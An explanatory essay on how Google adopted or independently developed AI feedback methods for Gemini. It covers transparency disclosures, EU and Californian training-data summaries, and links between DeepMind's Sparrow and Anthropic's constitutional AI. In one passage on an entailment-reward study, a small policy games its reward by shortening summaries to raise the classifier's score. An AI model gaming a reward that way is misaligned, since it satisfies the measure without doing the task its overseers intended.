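The row on AI labels is the most relevant to Google's 2023 experiments. Google has not said it used standard RLAIF, the method its researchers tested most thoroughly, for these Gemini models. The method it has described for Gemini 2.5 is closer to direct RLAIF, which the same researchers tested on only two tasks and with a small labeler.

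### Google's answers to Stanford

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. For the December 2025 index, Google answered CRFM's questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* contains these answers and a score of 0 or 1 for each.

Google received a point for naming the sources of its synthetic data. It used earlier and current Gemini models from the 1.5 and 2.X families to generate data that can include "synthetic voices or text conversations". It received another point for explaining the data's purpose. Its answer closely follows the safety section of the Gemini 2.5 report: models write hostile prompts, recipes inspired by constitutional AI help revise responses, and models produce the candidate responses used for the Data Reward Model.

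AI labels are missing from this list, even though Stanford CRFM defines a source of synthetic data as any "non-human mechanism" that generates data, which would include a model that labels pairs. But CRFM asked only about the five largest sources. Google's answer is also incomplete even for the data it had just mentioned, since it gives no purpose for the synthetic voices.

Google disclosed less about people's contributions. It did not name the sources of its new human-generated data, arguing that such details could help attackers manipulate or reconstruct the training data. It referred to general industry guidance instead of providing its instructions for annotators. When asked about the amount of training data, it answered "We do not disclose this". It received no points on these questions. Readers therefore can't compare the numbers of human and AI judgements, or the annotators' instructions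 with the critics' rubrics.

Google also described the same training stage in two ways. When Stanford CRFM asked for all the stages of development, Google listed "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". In its next answer, on the purpose of each stage, it called the stage "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback (RLHF/RLCF)". Someone who read only the list could reasonably but wrongly conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was trained without AI feedback.

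### Training data under European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro and models based on it, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, confirms that the company used synthetic data. Google "relied on" publicly available Gemini 3 models to generate this data, and says it "may use" fine-tuned internal models and others that do not count as general-purpose AI.

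A fine-tuned internal model could be used to judge answers or to write them. But the form covers only whether the developer used synthetic data, what kinds of media it included and which models produced it. It doesn't cover what the data was for, so a developer could give the same response for a million AI-written answers as for a million AI labels. The Critic's grades might not appear, since a reward that exists only during training may not count as training content.

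The form's questions about size don't help either, because they cover the training data as a whole, and the middle category for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Google mentions human-preference data in a general description but doesn't give an amount.

According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, California enacted a similar law, Assembly Bill 2013, in September 2024 and required disclosures by 1 January 2026. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the twelve categories of information that developers must summarise, including the number of data points, any cleaning or modification of the data, and whether they used synthetic data in training. A developer could answer yes to the last without indicating whether its models wrote responses, judged them or did both.

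### What silence can and cannot show

Google's short descriptions of training can leave out AI feedback even when it was used, as Gemini 2.5 shows. Google used a critic for this model and explained it in the safety section of the report, but left it out of the description of the dataset and the list of training stages it gave Stanford. Google doesn't seem to have been trying to hide the critic, since it named critic feedback elsewhere in its answers to Stanford.

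How much an omission should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the document was to mention the practice. Let p be the probability, before reading, that Google used AI labels for a model, and m the probability that the document would mention them if it had. If Google would never mention labels it had not used, then after reading a document that omits them, the probability is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)].

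Suppose p is 50%. For a short model card, m might be 20%, and the probability falls only to 44%. For a detailed account of how Google collected its preference data, m might be 90%, and it falls to 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the Gemini 2.5 report's passage on the Data Reward Model deserves more weight than several model cards. The cards also tend to repeat one another's wording, so the same sentence in five cards is not five independent pieces of evidence.

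The same reasoning applies to apparent changes over time. Google mentioned constitutional AI in its reports on Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 but not in the card for Gemini 3 Pro. The card is shorter than the reports, so comparing them mostly shows a difference in format. The two versions of the Gemini 1.0 report are easier to compare, but even there the missing words could be due to editing.

Google's reasons for secrecy also weaken any inference from what it leaves out. It told Stanford that details of its training data could help attackers, and that figures on computing power could help competitors. Both concerns would apply to preference data whether people or AI had labelled it. A company could therefore publish the same sentence about "human-preference data" whether it had millions of AI labels or none.

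## Did Google adopt AI feedback, arrive at it independently, or both?

Google has named Anthropic's constitutional AI as an inspiration for part of Gemini's training data, but that doesn't establish where Google's use of AI feedback came from. Researchers can adopt another laboratory's method after working on the same idea for years, and two laboratories can both take an idea from a third. The answer may also differ for written rules, AI labels and the methods used in Gemini.

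Google adopted an idea from Anthropic if its work came later and drew on Anthropic's. Evidence could include an explicit credit, borrowed data, or wording too distinctive to be a coincidence. Google arrived at an idea independently if it had the idea before or around the time Anthropic published it, or later got it from another source. Both can be true of one project, for instance if a team already had the general idea and then adopted Anthropic's specific method.

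An ordinary citation is weak evidence of adoption, because reviewers expect researchers to cite earlier work on their subject whether or not they learned anything from it. A statement that earlier work inspired a project is more informative. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose adoption and independence start out equally likely. If 98% of researchers who adopted a method would cite its inventor, and 90% of those who developed it separately but published later would too, a citation raises the probability of adoption from 50% to only 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90), or about 52%. If 50% of adopters and 10% of the others would say that the earlier work inspired them, such a statement raises the probability from 50% to about 83%.

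### Written rules

DeepMind did not get the idea of written rules from constitutional AI. It announced Sparrow twelve weeks before Anthropic's paper appeared, and Google had published LaMDA's safety objectives eight months before Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that their rules resemble LaMDA's objectives, although they wrote the rules to suit their own annotation tasks.

Anthropic did influence Sparrow in other ways. Sparrow's goals of being helpful, correct and harmless come from a 2021 Anthropic paper, which had "honest" instead of "correct". Glaese and colleagues changed the word because their methods did not address honesty directly. They also describe their reinforcement learning as similar to Anthropic's April 2022 work, and say they added self-play, web search, detailed rules and hostile questions written by a model.

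Anthropic's researchers in turn knew about Sparrow when they wrote the constitutional AI paper. Bai and colleagues remark that Sparrow's division of harmlessness into areas "has some commonality" with their constitution, and that their own principles, unlike Sparrow's rules, were "not carefully designed". They group Sparrow with LaMDA and InstructGPT as systems trained on human data. They credit the main ideas of constitutional AI to Jared Kaplan, in discussion with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath, none of whom worked on Sparrow.

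Sparrow's announcement is also unlikely to have given Anthropic the idea, because Anthropic would then have had only twelve weeks to devise the method, generate hundreds of thousands of revisions and labels, train the models and collect more than 18,000 human comparisons. However, its researchers could have heard about Sparrow earlier, because Deep Ganguli of Anthropic had commented on a draft of the Sparrow paper.

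There is much better evidence that Anthropic borrowed from Sparrow in 2023, when it wrote a longer constitution for its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reprints all 58 principles, and numbers 17 to 27 closely follow Sparrow's rules on topics including stereotypes, threats, insults, claims to have a body or feelings, relationships with the user, and medical and legal advice. Principle 26 and Sparrow's rule against financial advice end with the same sentence, "But it is ok to answer general questions about investment".

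Anthropic does not name Sparrow in that document, but it has acknowledged the influence elsewhere. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes the company as saying that the constitution drew on "principles proposed by other AI research labs", and identifies Sparrow as an example. *Living constitutions* (2026) lists the Sparrow rules as a source alongside the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The document's later date, the acknowledgement and the shared wording make this a clear case of adoption, but it was Anthropic that adopted from DeepMind.

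Anthropic had to rephrase Sparrow's rules because its AI labeler compares two responses. "Do not make statements which are threatening" became "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". If both responses contain a threat, they both break Sparrow's rule, but the labeler can still use Anthropic's principle to choose between them. Anthropic therefore took the content of the rules but not DeepMind's way of applying them. By the time Google credited constitutional AI in its Gemini report, in December 2023, Anthropic's constitution already contained rules adapted from DeepMind's.

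### Sparrow's proposal for AI help

DeepMind had also thought about using AI to help judge responses before Anthropic published its method. Glaese and colleagues write that they chose dialogue as Sparrow's task partly to prepare for using dialogue to supervise other models. They expected people would often need a discussion, with corrections and additional evidence, to decide whether a model had behaved well.

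Glaese and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable dialogue agent could supply the kind of corrections that four of the researchers made when they discussed one of Sparrow's answers. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, and then for someone kind and caring, "like you". Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love and that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed that the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed. A third then noticed a different flaw, that Sparrow had not made clear that it had no gender.

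In this proposal, people would still make the final judgement. The labels would resemble those in Google DeepMind's later fact-checking study more than those from Anthropic's feedback model. The proposal therefore shows that DeepMind was interested in AI help with supervision, but not that it had arrived at AI labels independently.

It also remained a proposal, and Glaese and colleagues describe the early evidence for such methods as mixed. OpenAI researchers had found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, but in another study, seeing explanations did not make people more accurate.

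### AI labels

Google's comparison of RLAIF with RLHF meets every test for adoption except distinctive wording, though it does use Anthropic's term "RLAIF". It appeared nine months after the constitutional AI paper. Lee and colleagues credit Anthropic with the first work on RLAIF and present their study as an answer to a question Anthropic left open. Two of their three tasks use preference data that Anthropic published. They mention Sparrow in their discussion of earlier work only as an example of RLHF.

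The use of Anthropic's data is weaker evidence that Google adopted the idea than the credit is. The dataset was public and widely used, and any comparison of AI and human labels needs human labels. A team that had thought of AI labels independently might well have chosen the same data.

After describing Anthropic's work, Lee and colleagues cite three papers on obtaining rewards from language models, one of which came from Google. They then write that "these works" inspired them to investigate whether a model could replace people in labelling preferences. The phrase covers at least those three papers and may also include Anthropic's.

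That paper is by Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, published three months before the RLAIF study. They wanted to stop models from adding unsupported claims to summaries of BBC news articles. Their method relies on textual entailment, the question of whether one text follows from another. A classifier with 11 billion parameters reads an article and a summary, and outputs "1" if the article supports the summary and "0" if it doesn't. The reward is

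(1 − α) × log P("1") − α × drift from the starting model,

where P("1") is the probability that the classifier gives to "1". If that probability is 0.9, its logarithm is about −0.1, and if it is 0.1, the logarithm is about −2.3. Training therefore favours summaries that the classifier considers well supported, subject to the usual drift penalty. Roit and colleagues set α to 0.1 or 0.2.

The method worked, but not as well as the classifier's scores indicated. Human raters found that the articles supported 57% of the best policy's summaries, compared with 27% for the supervised model it started from. The classifier accepted about 95% of the best policy's summaries. Many of the errors it missed were names, places or job titles that did not appear in the article. A much smaller policy raised its score by shortening its summaries to about half the length of the reference summaries.

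Roit and colleagues also compared their approach with RLHF. On Reddit posts from the collection that the RLAIF study later used, their classifier accepted 99.4% of their policy's summaries and 94.6% of those from an OpenAI policy trained on human feedback. This test favours their policy, which was trained on that classifier's scores, but a separate automatic measure showed a smaller difference in the same direction. They did not ask people to compare the two sets of summaries. Even so, a Google team had already compared a model's judgements with human feedback, and had given the cost of human labels as a reason for doing so.

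Roit and colleagues drew on research from outside Anthropic. They cite constitutional AI only in a list of papers that apply reinforcement learning to text. They explain their method through research on entailment, and cite a 2018 summarisation paper that had already used an entailment score as part of the reward. In that paper, the model compared the new summary with a human-written reference summary, whereas Roit and colleagues compared it directly with the article.

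However, their classifier was not AI feedback in the full sense, because it had learned from a public dataset of text pairs labelled by people, much as Sparrow's rule reward model had learned from human ratings. The main difference is that the classifier needed no new labels for the summarisation task. Replacing preference annotators with a prompted general language model was a further step, which Anthropic had published first.

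The two Google studies also had people in common. Johan Ferret co-wrote both. Lee and colleagues thank eleven people for the reinforcement learning infrastructure they used, and eight of the eleven co-wrote the entailment paper. The RLAIF team therefore used tools built largely by colleagues who had already trained a policy on a classifier's judgements. Both studies also combine the reward and the drift penalty in the same way, with weights that add up to 1.

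A third line of work at Google also preceded constitutional AI. In October 2022, Google researchers including Le Hou published *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, in which a model answered reasoning questions many times and then trained on the answers it had given most often. The model selected its own training examples without human labels, though it did so by counting answers rather than judging them. Bai and colleagues cite the paper as recent related work. Lee and colleagues also cite it, and thank Hou for suggesting improvements to their prompts.

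Direct RLAIF seems to draw less on Anthropic's work than the rest of the study does. Like the method in Roit and colleagues' entailment paper, it does not use a separate reward model like the one Anthropic trained. This similarity may not mean that one method came from the other, because Lee and colleagues thank five other people for helping to develop direct RLAIF, and none of them worked on the entailment paper. Google probably developed this part itself, though it is unclear which earlier work it came from.

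### Shared origins

DeepMind and Anthropic also drew on the same earlier research. The RLHF method that both used goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. In its experiments, people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and a reward model learned from their choices. Two of the paper's six authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later joined Anthropic and co-wrote the constitutional AI paper.

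In 2018, researchers at the two organisations proposed three ways for AI to help people supervise more capable systems:

- In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case.
- In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of a model, and the model then learns to produce such answers itself.
- In recursive reward modelling, models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate a model on a harder one.

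Glaese and colleagues cite all three as background for their proposal about dialogue. Bai and colleagues cite debate and amplification when they discuss using AI to extend human supervision. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, wrote it with Amodei and Paul Christiano and later supervised the Sparrow project at DeepMind. Bai and colleagues thank Christiano for discussions about constitutional AI.

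OpenAI's 2022 study of critiques was another shared source. Glaese and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI could help human judges. Bai and colleagues list it among works on self-critique and natural-language feedback whose methods are "very similar" to their own critique-and-revision stage. The study could therefore have encouraged DeepMind to help its annotators with AI and Anthropic to replace some of its annotators.

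The two laboratories also had direct contact through several people.

| Person | Connection with DeepMind | Connection with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | First author of DeepMind's paper on red teaming with language models | An author of the constitutional AI paper |
| Deep Ganguli | Commented on the draft of the Sparrow paper | An author of the constitutional AI paper |
| Maja Trebacz | One of the four lead authors of the Sparrow paper | Commented on the draft of the constitutional AI paper |
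| Geoffrey Irving | One of Sparrow's supervisors | Co-wrote the debate paper with Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic |

Perez is a particularly close link. Four of his co-authors on the red-teaming paper later worked on Sparrow, including Irving and Amelia Glaese, Sparrow's first author. Sparrow's team used the red-teaming paper's method to generate hostile questions, and Bai and colleagues hoped constitutional AI would make such methods easier to use on a larger scale.

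These connections show that ideas could easily have passed between the laboratories, but they don't show which ideas did. People usually comment on a draft after the main experiments are finished, so Ganguli and Trebacz may have had little effect on either method. The connections do make complete independence unlikely. DeepMind and Anthropic each wrote rules for a dialogue agent within a few months of each other, and they shared goals, sources and some acquaintances.

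### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind's robotics researchers acknowledged Anthropic's influence more explicitly. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) used language models to choose tasks for a fleet of robots in Google's offices and kitchens. They wrote a "robot constitution", which they describe as inspired by methods like constitutional AI. Its first rules adapt Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Other rules require the robots to avoid people, animals, sharp objects and electrical equipment, and to turn down tasks that need two arms.

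One model proposes tasks with these rules in its prompt, and a model is then told to reject any unsuitable ones. The researchers tested this on five scenes with people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals. Including the constitution raised the number of safe and feasible proposals from 9 of 50 to 35 of 50. When the researchers also used the constitution to filter the proposals, 30 tasks remained, of which 25 were acceptable. The test was small, and the remaining failures show why people still had to supervise the robots.

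The constitution worked through prompts and did not supply a reward, so it could affect training only indirectly, by determining which tasks the robots attempted and thus what data they collected. The project is good evidence that Google DeepMind adopted the idea and name of a constitution, but it doesn't show whether the company adopted RLAIF.

Ahn and colleagues do not cite Sparrow, although their own laboratory, DeepMind, had published its rules sixteen months earlier. They may not have known the work, or they may have thought that a model criticising its own proposals was closer to Anthropic's method, which it was. A historian who relied on their references would wrongly conclude that DeepMind had learned about written rules for AI from Anthropic.

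A year later, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write the rules as well as apply them. Gemini suggested a dangerous change to a photograph of an ordinary scene, such as adding a small child next to a robot, and an image model made the change. Gemini then wrote instructions that a robot might receive in that situation and rules that would prevent harm. Decisions made under the best of the resulting constitutions matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than decisions made under constitutions written by people.

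Sermanet and colleagues write that their work "builds on" constitutional AI, and cite Anthropic and AutoRT. But in their test, they ask a model whether a single instruction violates the constitution, true or false. This is closer to the yes-or-no question in Sparrow's rule reward model than to Anthropic's choice between two responses. They also examine whether general or specific rules work better. Sparrow's team had tested this in 2022, but in their review of earlier research on the question, Sermanet and colleagues discuss a later paper by Anthropic's researchers.

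None of this means that they secretly took their method from Sparrow. Asking whether something breaks a rule is an obvious way to use a rule, so a resemblance this general is weak evidence of influence. The two robotics papers' credits to Anthropic are also not independent of each other. Pierre Sermanet and Alex Irpan co-wrote both papers, so the second may have followed the first.

### The sources of Gemini's methods

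For Gemini, the evidence of adoption is strongest for the fine-tuning data. Google credited constitutional AI by name, a year after Anthropic published it. Google adopted the procedure but used its own content policies as the constitutions instead of Anthropic's principles.

Google probably meant to name constitutional AI rather than Sparrow. Demis Hassabis was an author of the Sparrow paper and led Google DeepMind when it released Gemini 1.0, so the unit's leadership knew about Sparrow. But constitutional AI was the closer precedent for a recipe in which a model revises responses.

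The origin of the Critic that helped train Gemini 2.5 is harder to trace. The Critic is a form of direct RLAIF, which Google researchers had published by 2024, and its written rubrics resemble Sparrow's rules in some respects. But OpenAI had also published its rule-based rewards in 2024, and Anthropic had made the general idea of AI feedback widely known. The Critic could have come from any or several of these sources, and its design alone is not enough to determine which.
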